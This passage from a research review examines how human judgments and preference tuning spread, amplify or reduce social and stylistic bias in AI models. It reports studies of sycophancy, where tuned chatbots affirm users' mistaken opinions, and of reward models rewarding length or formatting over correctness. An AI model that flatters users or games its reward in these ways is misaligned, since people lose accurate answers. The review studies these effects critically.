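Part of the network's influence came from people's belief that they were seeing an AI system's answers. In two more groups of 50, the researchers misled participants about the source of the answers. When people believed the network's answers came from a person, their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.28% in the last. When they believed human answers came from an AI system, it rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both increases were about half as large as the increase among people who saw the network's answers and knew their source.

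This experiment supports both sides of the dispute. People introduced the bias, since the same network had almost none when it learned from correct answers. But the network caused most of the bias's growth, and a chain of people passing on similar answers did not amplify it. The bias was 3 points in the original labels and 15 in the network, so looking only at the labels would make the human contribution seem harmless, and looking only at the network might lead someone to blame the algorithm for all of it.

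Glickman and Sharot's finding that a model can influence people's judgments also complicates the idea that fresh human labels keep a training loop stable. In Taori and Hashimoto's simulation of models that learn from their own answers, the human labels in each round come from an unchanging source. If the people who supply the labels have been using the model, their labels may drift with it. However, Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of the people the first had influenced, and they don't know how long the influence lasts.

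The influence can also help. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made large random errors.

With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.62 to 2.66 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. They had to give their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they were learning from it rather than copying it. Relative to the starting levels, the two effects were about the same size, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People are unlikely to correct for a biased system's influence if they don't notice it.

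The experiments with faces and dots show how a bias can spread, but a tendency to see sadness is not a social stereotype. To study a social stereotype, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Roos and colleagues also studied. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. In the United States, men of all ethnicities make up 44.3% of financial managers.

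Participants saw six faces (a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups) and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose the white man 32.36% of the time before and 38.20% after. Among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.42% to 27.28%.

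This last experiment, with 100 participants, shows that a model's stereotyped output can influence people. It doesn't show that human perceptual judgments caused the stereotype, because Stable Diffusion learned from pictures and captions on the web. The evidence that bias can pass from people to a model and back to people comes from the work on sad and happy faces.

### Whose judgments, and does it help to model disagreement?

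Most of these studies average many people's answers, so the result depends on who took part. In the engineer example, let g be the share of raters who go by gender, with the rest going by activity. The averaged similarities give the woman in the workshop a score of

0.7 − 0.4g

With equal numbers of each kind of rater, she scores 0.5. No single rater's similarities would produce that score, and you can't tell from it that the raters disagreed. If three-quarters of the raters go by gender, she scores 0.4.

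Researchers often don't report who their annotators were. Andrews and colleagues cite a review of 113 computer vision publications, only five of which gave any information about annotators' demographics. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that developers may not realise they are choosing whom to align with.

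Averaging people's judgments also works poorly for some questions. Wynn and colleagues tested ten qualities, and difficulty was the only one for which human-like similarities did not help with new actions. They suspect this is because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, and suggest that aligning a program with one individual might work better.

Andrews and colleagues built a model that can do something like this. They recorded which worker made each judgment, along with the worker's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity. Their network describes every face with the same set of numbers, but learns how much each worker relies on each number. For worker a, the similarity of faces i and j is

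sim_a(i, j) = Σ_d m_ad² w_id w_jd

where w_id is face i's value on dimension d, and m_ad, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the worker gives to that dimension.

Suppose workers pick the odd one out from two women and a man. Both women have a value of 1 for "female", the man and one of the women have a value of 1 for "long face", and all other values are 0. A worker with a weight of 1 for "female" and 0.5 for "long face" gives the two women a similarity of 1, and the man and the long-faced woman a similarity of 0.25. By the usual odd-one-out formula, this worker picks the man 54% of the time. A worker with the weights reversed picks him only 26% of the time, and usually picks the woman whose face isn't long.

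To test the model, the researchers collected 22 to 25 judgments on each of 1,000 new triplets. A model that gives everyone the same answer could be right at most 65.5% of the time, by always predicting the majority's choice. The versions with weights for each individual matched or exceeded this. Some of the apparent noise in similarity judgments therefore seems to come from consistent differences in what people pay attention to. Andrews and colleagues also conclude that workers' social and cultural backgrounds influence their judgments, and recommend recruiting a diverse group.

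Modeling disagreement helps a developer see differences between raters that an average hides. If the weights show that some raters rely heavily on gender when judging who looks like an engineer, the developer can consider whether those ratings belong in the training data. However, the approach requires many judgments from each person. The face dataset has an average of about 388 per worker.

Modeling each rater separately is less useful against a bias that nearly everyone shares. If every rater sees slightly more sadness than is there, each rater's model will reproduce that skew. Fitting a model to a single user can also make bias worse, because a user who judges by gender will get a program that gives the woman in the workshop 0.3, with no one else's answers to moderate it.

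A developer could instead decide that gender shouldn't count and set the weights for "male" and "female" to zero. That would be a rule about what is relevant, like the instruction to ignore a kitchen, rather than an attempt to match how people see faces. It also wouldn't fully remove gender, since a model could infer it from remaining dimensions such as "facial hair" or "balding".

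## Does tuning on human preferences reduce or strengthen bias?

Preference tuning reduced bias when the preferences went against a skew the model already had, and when a question made it obvious that a social group was involved. It strengthened bias when the preferences matched that skew, and when the wording left the group ambiguous.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

A reward model, which learns from people's choices between outputs, usually turns the difference between two rewards, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

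P(people prefer output 1 to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model fit to these choices gives the longer answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then tune the main model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

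tuned odds = base odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

where the odds compare how often the model produces each kind of output. If the base model writes long and short answers equally often and β is 1, the tuned model writes long ones 60% of the time, just as people chose them. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and 98% of the answers are long. A tuned model can therefore exaggerate a preference even if its reward model learned that preference exactly.

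The same arithmetic shows when preferences restrain a bias. Suppose a generator shows men in 90% of its videos, and β is 0.5. If annotators prefer the video of a man in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the share of men rises to 95%. If they prefer the video of a woman in 60% of the pairs, it falls to 80%. If they have no preference, it stays at 90%. Real training follows this formula only roughly, partly because reward models make mistakes.

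### Length and formatting

The same amplification occurs with answer length, which involves no social prejudice. In hh-rlhf, a public collection of choices between chatbot answers, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). Singhal and colleagues (2024), cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), found that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons across open collections, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) that preference tuning greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the data.

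Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public collection of preference data and tested it on pairs of right and wrong answers written in various styles. It scored the right answer higher 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or had more formatting, and 70.6% of the time when the styles matched. When the wrong answer was longer or had more formatting, it scored the right one higher only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

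They then estimated how each training pair affected these results, gave the pairs new weights and trained again. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer and fell to 73.6% on pairs where it favoured the right one, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The new reward model had learned from the same preferences but relied less on style. Because the researchers chose the weights to change results on this benchmark, the improvement may not carry over to others, and accuracy on a second benchmark dropped by 1.4 points.

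A chatbot can learn to write longer answers from a reward model. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tuned a version of Llama 3 on answers that a reward model had ranked. Its answers became about 20% longer. They also improved. After a correction for length, another language model chose them over a competitor's 38% of the time, up from 26%. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for length from the rewards, the tuned model's answers were slightly shorter than the original's, and the corrected figure reached 44%. The improvement therefore did not require the extra length.

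Correcting for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some models whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness preferred short wrong answers to right ones. People also sometimes have good reasons to want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

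### Following gender through a video generator

*From Preferences to Prejudice* follows gender and ethnicity through the whole process, from people's choices between pictures, to the reward models that learn from those choices, to the video generators that developers tune with the reward models. It covers 42 everyday activities, such as baking, fishing and reading, that earlier research had linked to gender or ethnicity. To measure gender, the researchers asked for videos of, say, "an East Asian person" baking cookies, with ten videos for each combination of activity and ethnicity. Their score is

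(men − women) / (men + women)

so 0.5 means three men for every woman. The corresponding share of men is (1 + score)/2, or 75% in this case.

The human choices came from two public collections, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which annotators picked the picture that better matched a caption. When one picture showed a man and the other a woman, HPDv2 annotators more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic annotators more often preferred the woman for 11 of 18. These splits are fairly weak evidence of a preference. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

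The researchers tested three reward models, all fine-tuned from CLIP. HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2 and PickScore on Pick-a-Pic. The developers of HPSv2.1 have not released its training data. Each model scored generated pictures of men and women doing the same activity against a caption that said only "person". CLIP scored the women slightly higher, by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, while HPSv2.0 scored the men higher by 0.60. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored the women higher by 0.10 and 0.12, but neither average differed significantly from CLIP's.

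The researchers also built two reward models with a deliberate gender preference. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender. For one model they marked the man as better in every pair, and for the other, the woman. They added about 540,000 ordinary pairs from HPDv2 to each set.

Finally, they tuned the same base generator with each of the five reward models.

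| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference for men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In all five cases, the share of men moved in the direction of the reward model's preference. This is good evidence that preference tuning can strengthen or reduce a gender skew, depending on the preferences. PickScore was trained on ordinary human choices, and tuning with it removed about half of the generator's excess of men.

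The strength of the reward models' gender preferences did not predict how much the share of men changed. The model built to prefer women had a much stronger preference for them than HPSv2.1, but it reduced the share of men slightly less. On average, HPSv2.1 and PickScore were barely distinguishable from CLIP, yet they had large effects. Perhaps they favour some style of picture in which this generator tends to show women. A reward model with no gender preference would have been a useful control to show how much the share of men changes for other reasons. The researchers decided against training one, arguing that a neutral signal would reinforce the generator's existing skew. In the idealised formula, though, it would leave the skew unchanged.

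These results also change how we should interpret the increases in male bias score after tuning in two generators. In InstructVideo, the share of men rose from 74% to 76%. The average change was not statistically significant, although the increases for Black and Indian people were. In T2V-Turbo, the share of men rose from 88% to 92%. T2V-Turbo's preference scorer was HPSv2.1, but when the researchers used HPSv2.1 alone on a closely related generator, the share of men fell sharply. This strengthens the suspicion that the increase in T2V-Turbo came from its two video–text matching models.

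The deliberately biased reward models show that developers can steer a generator by choosing its preference data. But the researchers used a rule about which gender to favour, rather than annotators' choices, to rank the pictures of men and women in the 2.94 million pairs. The result therefore supports the claim that developers can correct bias deliberately more than the claim that ordinary human preferences reduce it. The researchers suggest that some mixture of pairs favouring men and pairs favouring women would give a balanced generator, and they advise developers to consult the people affected about what counts as fair representation.

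### Ethnicity

The results for ethnicity are harder to interpret. The researchers asked for videos of "a person" and took each group's share of the videos minus one-seventh, the share each of the seven groups would have if all appeared equally. By this measure, tuning with HPSv2.1 reduced the over-representation of white people from 0.64 to 0.43, which the researchers count as an improvement.

However, the score for Middle Eastern people after the same tuning is −0.43, and no score on this measure should be lower than −1/7, or about −0.14. The published scores make sense if the researchers actually subtracted an equal share for each group that *appeared* in a generator's videos. Four groups appeared in the base generator's videos, but only two, white and Middle Eastern people, appeared after tuning with HPSv2.1. On that reading, white people made up 89% (0.64 + 0.25) of the people in the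 base generator's videos and 93% (0.43 + 0.50) after tuning, so their over-representation increased.

The study's measure of diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen videos show people from different ethnic groups, supports this reading. It fell from 0.143 to 0.098 after tuning with HPSv2.1 and to 0.126 with HPSv2.0, where again only two groups appeared. With PickScore, it rose slightly to 0.147, and five groups appeared. Tuning with either PickScore or HPSv2.1 therefore made the generator's portrayals of gender more even, but HPSv2.1 also made ethnicity less varied, while PickScore did not.

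The loss of diversity doesn't seem to come simply from annotators preferring pictures of white people. Such pictures accounted for 43% of the preferences in HPDv2, but that figure depends partly on which pictures the annotators saw. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, scored pictures of white people lower, relative to pictures of other groups, than CLIP did.

### Steadier portrayals, and who labelled them

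Generated people sometimes change appearance partway through a video, so the researchers measured the share of frames that matched each video's most common apparent gender and ethnicity. For ethnicity, the share was 57% in the base generator's videos and rose to between 71% and 83% after tuning with the three existing reward models. For gender, it rose from 89% to between 94% and 98%.

Tuning made steadier portrayals more common whether it increased the share of men or reduced it, so they are not more biased in themselves. But a viewer may find a stereotype more convincing if the person on screen looks the same throughout, without flicker that might mark the video as artificial. Tuning with HPSv2.0 both increased the share of men and made portrayals steadier.

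All these figures depend on labels chosen by a vote among three vision-language models, which were given 16 frames from each video. The only gender labels available were "man" and "woman". The researchers compared the voted labels with human labels for 400 videos and found a correlation of 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the ethnicity results are less reliable.

Vision-language models may also infer gender from the activity, which is the tendency the study is trying to measure in the generator. If they label every indistinct motorcyclist a man, the generator's score will include some of their own bias. A constant error would not affect the comparison before and after tuning, but tuning may also make people easier to see, which would change how often the labelling models have to guess. That change might also explain some of the gain in stability, but it is unlikely to explain a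 fall in the share of men from 90% to 61%, because the models' gender labels closely matched people's.

### Direct questions and word associations

Language models can improve on direct questions about race while their indirect associations stay biased. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reported that models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, and Bai and colleagues (2025) found biased associations in models that seemed unbiased when asked directly. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) cite both studies in *Aligned but Blind* and add a comparison with the base model to see whether tuning contributes to the gap between direct answers and indirect associations.

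They gave 9,232 prompts to two versions of Llama 3 70B, from before and after the developer tuned it. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. Implicit prompts asked the model to match the words itself. The researchers kept the two kinds of prompt similar in length, wording and content. They measured implicit bias as the share of answers that matched "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words, which would be about 50% if the model matched words at random.

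| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit association with "black" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Tuning nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotype but made the implicit association much more consistent. Because both models always gave their most likely answer, a moderate change in the underlying probabilities could have produced this large change in the answers.

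It is debatable whether the second row measures racial bias, because "black" and "white" are also colours. When the prompt specified colours, the tuned model's figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without the clarification. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was 38.5%, so the model linked the negative words less often with the names associated with Black people. The tuned model may therefore mostly associate the colour with bad things, as many English expressions do. Sun and colleagues count any answer that someone could plausibly read as racial, because they argue that harmless intentions do not make a statement harmless. The study therefore gives stronger evidence about ambiguous words than about how the model would treat a person it could identify as Black.

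Their proposed explanation is that tuning taught the model to avoid stereotypes when a prompt is clearly about race, but also made it less likely to represent an ambiguous "black" as a racial term, so it doesn't apply that safeguard there. To test this on the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the tuned model, the copied activity favoured "colour" over "race" by 0.188 on their scale, about as much as when the original prompt had specified colour. In the base model, the difference was close to zero.

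They then tried to reduce the bias by making the tuned 8B model represent race *more*. Copying in activity from a phrase clearly about race lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training of only the model's early layers, on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, lowered it to 42.3%. This training also reduced explicit agreement from 61.1% to 11.5%, though the model failed to give a clear answer more often (3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%).

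These experiments support the proposed mechanism, at least for these two words in one family of models. They also suggest that the improvement on direct questions doesn't occur in every model, since the tuned 8B model agreed with the stereotype far more often than the tuned 70B model did. They can't show how much of the change came from human preferences, because the comparison covers everything the developer did after the initial training.

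### What the base model already had

Much of the bias in a tuned model can come from its base model. In the training videos for ModelScope and VideoCrafter-2, the base models for InstructVideo and T2V-Turbo, men made up about 45% of the people doing the 42 activities. Yet before any preference tuning, the two models showed men 74% and 88% of the time. This skew was far larger than the 2 to 4 points that tuning later added. *From Preferences to Prejudice* suggests that it may have come from the image generators underlying the video models.

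In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared gender associations in the public training data of a language model, OLMo 7B, with those in its responses. For 220 occupations, they counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation in a sample of Dolma, the text collection used to train the model. They then generated more than 3 million long-form responses about the same occupations with the base model and two tuned versions. One tuned version had been trained on example answers, and the other had also gone through preference tuning.

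Their score is the average distance from an even split between men and women. A score of 0.25, for example, means a typical split of 75% to 25%, with either gender ahead.

| Occupations | Training text | Base model | After example answers | After preferences too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Protective service | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
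| Engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The base model amplified the shortage of women in its training text, but tuning led the final version to over-represent women in most occupations. As a result, construction and protective service moved closer to an even split, while cleaning and healthcare support moved further away. This looks like a general shift towards women, similar to the general tilt towards "man" that accounted for most of the amplification in the COCO photographs. Stereotypes remained, because occupations associated with men gained fewer women than others did.

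The comparison with the base model is also imperfect because Thaler and colleagues gave that model unfinished sentences to complete but asked the tuned versions questions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompts. The two tuned versions answered the same kind of question, so comparing them is a better test of preference tuning. Between them, the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.25.

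However, the preference data came from another language model, so this result is not evidence about human preferences. The average imbalance between male and female words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues think this contrast may have pushed the model towards mentioning women. If so, training on a preference for more balanced answers led the model to overrepresent women.

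Other biases seem to depend more on tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change their answers because of a cue in the prompt, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Base models almost never did this, but their internal activity contained a faint trace of the pattern linked to it, and tuning made that pattern three to five times stronger. The study also considers the objection that tuned models may simply respond more to anything that resembles an instruction.

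This kind of bias may not require preference tuning either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which training five models on warm conversations, with no preference tuning, made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' incorrect beliefs.

Researchers have asked the same question about cognitive biases, the systematic reasoning errors that psychologists study in people. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found such biases in tuned language models but left open whether they came from pretraining, tuning or both. As its title indicates, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) later concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that tuning modifies them.

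Base models unaffected by tuning are also getting harder to find. The developers of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, used earlier tuned models to filter its initial training data and write some of it. Preferences that shaped the earlier models could therefore have influenced Qwen2.5 before its own tuning began.

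## Against what baseline should a gain or loss of bias be counted?

Suppose an image generator shows a man in 80% of its pictures of architects. A developer tunes it on human judgments, the share falls, and the developer says the model is less biased. Whether that is true depends on what the share should have been, and there are at least four possible baselines.

### Four baselines

All the numbers in this example are invented. Men are 70% of the architects in the generator's training pictures, which is the baseline for bias amplification. They are 60% of working architects, but the public, when surveyed, estimates 75%. The fourth possible baseline is an equal split, 50%, which requires no data. The table gives the model's distance from each baseline, in percentage points, before tuning and for two possible outcomes of tuning.

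| Baseline | Men | Before (80% men) | After, if 65% men | After, if 55% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Workforce | 60% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Public belief | 75% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal rates | 50% | 30 | 15 | 5 |

A fall to 65% counts as an improvement against every baseline except public belief. A fall to 55% counts as an improvement against the workforce or an equal split, but as a loss against the training data or public belief.

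When the share of men falls from x to y, the model moves closer to every baseline below the midpoint, (x + y)/2, and further from every baseline above it. For a fall from 80% to 55%, the midpoint is 67.5%, with two of the four baselines below it and two above. For a fall from 80% to 76%, the midpoint is 78%, and all four baselines are below it, so the change is an improvement against each of them.

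The table counts both too many men and too few as errors. A measure that counts only exaggeration would score the model at 55% as having weakened the link in its data, so the developer also has to say whether having too few men matters.

The choice is easier for some systems, such as programs that tag photographs. The person in a picture usually looks like a man or a woman to most viewers, so each tag can be right or wrong. A request for "an architect" has no right answer, and Wang and Russakovsky make the same point about sentences with a missing word, where researchers have to set the expected rates themselves. They tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, on sentences linking pronouns with occupations, and scored the same outputs against several sets of expected rates.

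| Expected rates | Task-to-attribute amplification |
|---|---|
| Equal, "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Equal, "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| Counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

Wikipedia was part of the model's training data, so the table applies three of the four baselines to a real model. The model amplifies bias relative to equal rates but not relative to the workforce. Even using equal rates as the baseline requires deciding how many pronouns to include. Wang and Russakovsky warn against taking the last row as evidence that the model is unbiased, because it favours "he" overall. This strengthens the skew in some occupations and weakens it in others, and the effects largely cancel out in the average.

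They say the choice of baseline involves value judgments and should depend on the use. A publisher illustrating an article about today's architects has a reason to want 60%, while a school making a careers poster may prefer 50%. A goal of 75% is harder to justify. Public belief is more useful for diagnosis, because a model closer to what people believe than to the facts has probably picked up a stereotype. But a developer who measures success by agreement with people will count a move towards 75% as progress.

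### Which training pictures count?

The value of the training-data baseline depends on which pictures go into it. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion with its training collection, LAION, for 62 occupations. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures for each prompt and occupation. For the baseline, they took 500 random training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. They used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in both sets.

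If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. The formula measures each skew as a distance from 50%, so it gives 40 − 25 = 15 points and relies on the equal-rates baseline as well as the training data. The average over all prompts and the occupations whose majority gender stayed the same was 12.57 points.

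Seshadri and colleagues then noticed that more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They stated it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. At those rates, if 20 of 100 pictured mechanics were women, dropping every caption that states a gender would leave about 6 women and 56 men, and women's share would fall from 20% to about 10%. For engineers, women were 40% of the people in captions with gender words and 10% in captions without them. The 10% matches the share of women the model generated.

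| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

This is good evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike texts, but some of it remains unexplained. With both restrictions in place, amplification was still significantly above zero for two of the four prompts. It reached 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", compared with 2.05 points when the prompts were captions without gender words. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

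The finding explains the 10% but does not help the person who typed "engineer" and got nine men for every woman. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. Their finding also shows human judgment entering the model through raw data. People wrote "female mechanic" for a woman but only "mechanic" for a man, which taught the model that the plain word means a man.

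A later and far more thorough count, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, reports automatic labels of perceived gender and ethnicity for about 200 million people in the smaller LAION collection. A linear formula using how often each gender appears with a given term in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. This ties the models' bias closely to their data but doesn't show whether they amplify it, because a linear formula would also fit perfectly if a model doubled every skew in its data.

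### Pictures, words and the workforce

A model can match its training data exactly and still misrepresent the world, because the data may be inaccurate. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) measured how far online images and text are off on gender. They took the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" or "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to judge the gender of the faces. For text, they used word embeddings trained on Google News and measured whether each category lay closer to words like "she" or words like "he". Both measures run from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

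For the 685 occupations with matching official US figures, the average scores were 0 in the text, 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images. For the workforce and the images, a score s corresponds to a share of men of (1 + s)/2, so men made up 54% of the average occupation in the workforce and 57.5% in the images. That gap is modest, but images were also more extreme than text in both directions, with female-typed categories more female and male-typed ones more male. An average across occupations partly hides this.

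The images nearly matched public opinion. A separate group of 2,500 people said which gender they most expected in each category. Images were more male than these answers by 0.025, and text was less male by 0.084. A model that faithfully reproduced Google's images would therefore score zero for bias against its training data and close to zero against public opinion, but would still overrepresent men relative to the workforce.

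The text figure calls for some caution because Guilbeault and colleagues stretched its scale so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male scored 1. A text score of 0 therefore does not represent a 50% share. Guilbeault and colleagues report that other ways of scaling gave similar results.

Beliefs also change. In an experiment with 423 participants, some searched Google for pictures of occupations and others for written descriptions, and then everyone rated the gender they associated with each occupation. Those who had searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings, by 0.06 on average. The occupation "model" scored −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. If pictures shift beliefs and developers then use those beliefs as a standard, a biased generator could look less biased over time without changing.

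When the actual workforce and an equal split agree, a departure from them is a distortion whichever baseline one prefers. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, chose age for roughly this reason. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, yet women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The researchers also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write almost 35,000 résumés for applicants with male or female names. On average, the applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of experience than those with men's names.

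Even here, the baseline depends on which population is chosen. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger than male ones according to their published birth dates, so those pictures are accurate about celebrities but misleading about everyone else.

### Doctors, nurses and "she"

Language models allow a more direct comparison between belief and fact. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Grammatically, "she" could be either person. They used 15 such sentences, each in four versions that varied the pronoun and the order of the occupations, and asked every question three times.

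The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. Otherwise they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". When names made each person's occupation clear, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models were right at least 97% of the time, so the stereotype affected the answer only when the sentence was ambiguous.

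Kotek and colleagues then correlated the models' choices with earlier ratings of how male or female each occupation seems and with official US employment figures.

| Pronoun | Correlation with perceptions | Correlation with employment figures |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "She" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The models followed perceptions more closely than facts for "he", but the difference for "she" is too small to be strong evidence. The researchers also chose the occupations based on their perceived gender, which may have favoured perceptions in the comparison.

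They conclude that the models amplify bias beyond both standards, at least for women, because "she" led to stereotypically female occupations more often than either standard predicted. This conclusion is weaker. If women are 45% of doctors and 90% of nurses, and there is no other information, "she" refers to the nurse with a probability of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.45), or two-thirds. A model that always gives the likelier answer will say "nurse" every time, even if it has learned the employment figures perfectly. The models gave the same answer to all three repetitions 90% of the time, which fits that explanation. The answers users see are still biased, but this doesn't show that the models have learned to exaggerate gender differences in employment.

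Kotek and colleagues also object to employment figures as a standard. Few women work in some professions because past barriers kept them out, and a model that repeats the figures may discourage the next generation. That is a good reason to doubt that a model should always match the workforce, but researchers can still use the figures to measure how far a model departs from them.

Later studies have applied both standards to more occupations. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) covers 106 of them and converts perception ratings from 1 to 7 into percentages:

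male association = (rating − 1)/6 × 100%

When ratings are converted to percentages, a 5.5 out of 7 for maleness becomes 75%, but the person who gave that rating has not necessarily estimated that three-quarters of the occupation's workers are men. Guilbeault and colleagues asked people which gender they most *expected*, which raises the same difficulty. Baselines built from people's beliefs are good enough for ranking occupations, but probably not for measuring gaps of a few points.

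Official figures need interpretation too. The US statistics have one category for "writers and authors", while the perception ratings treat the two separately. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) builds its factual standard from the same source, and its figure for "teacher" is an average over job titles from preschool to university, weighted by the number of workers. A generator asked for a teacher might reasonably show either a preschool or a lecture hall, and the expected share of women would be very different in each.

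### What follows if no baseline is neutral?

Defenders of human-aligned models sometimes reply to the worry about human bias by saying that there is no neutral alternative. This reply runs together three claims:

- No training process is free of human choices.
- No measure of bias is free of a standard.
- Aligning a model with human judgments lowers its bias.

The claim about training has strong support, since people take the pictures, write the captions, set the filters and design the learner. The claim about measurement is nearly a matter of definition. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an opinion survey that reaches people only at work and so misses the unemployed. To call that survey biased, one must have in mind whose opinions it was meant to capture.

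Neither claim indicates whether human judgments will increase or reduce a model's bias. Both were true of Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, where human judgment made the bias worse.

The two claims only remove the dilemma's unstated premise. That leaves open whether the data-driven model is more biased than the aligned one, less biased, or about the same, even though neither is neutral.

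Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that without a neutral point the question has no answer. That doesn't follow either. The survey that misses the unemployed is worse than one that includes them, if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, and we can say so without owning a perfect survey. *Bias of AI-generated content* does something similar with news articles. It takes articles from *The New York Times* and Reuters as the standard and measures how far each language model's versions depart from them in the balance of male and female words. The average difference was 16.9 points for one version of GPT-3 and 15.4 for ChatGPT, a model of the same size tuned with human feedback. Newspapers are hardly neutral about gender, but the comparison still has a definite result. (It is weaker as evidence for human feedback, to which the paper credits the improvement, because the margins of error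 overlap slightly and models of equal size can differ in other ways.)

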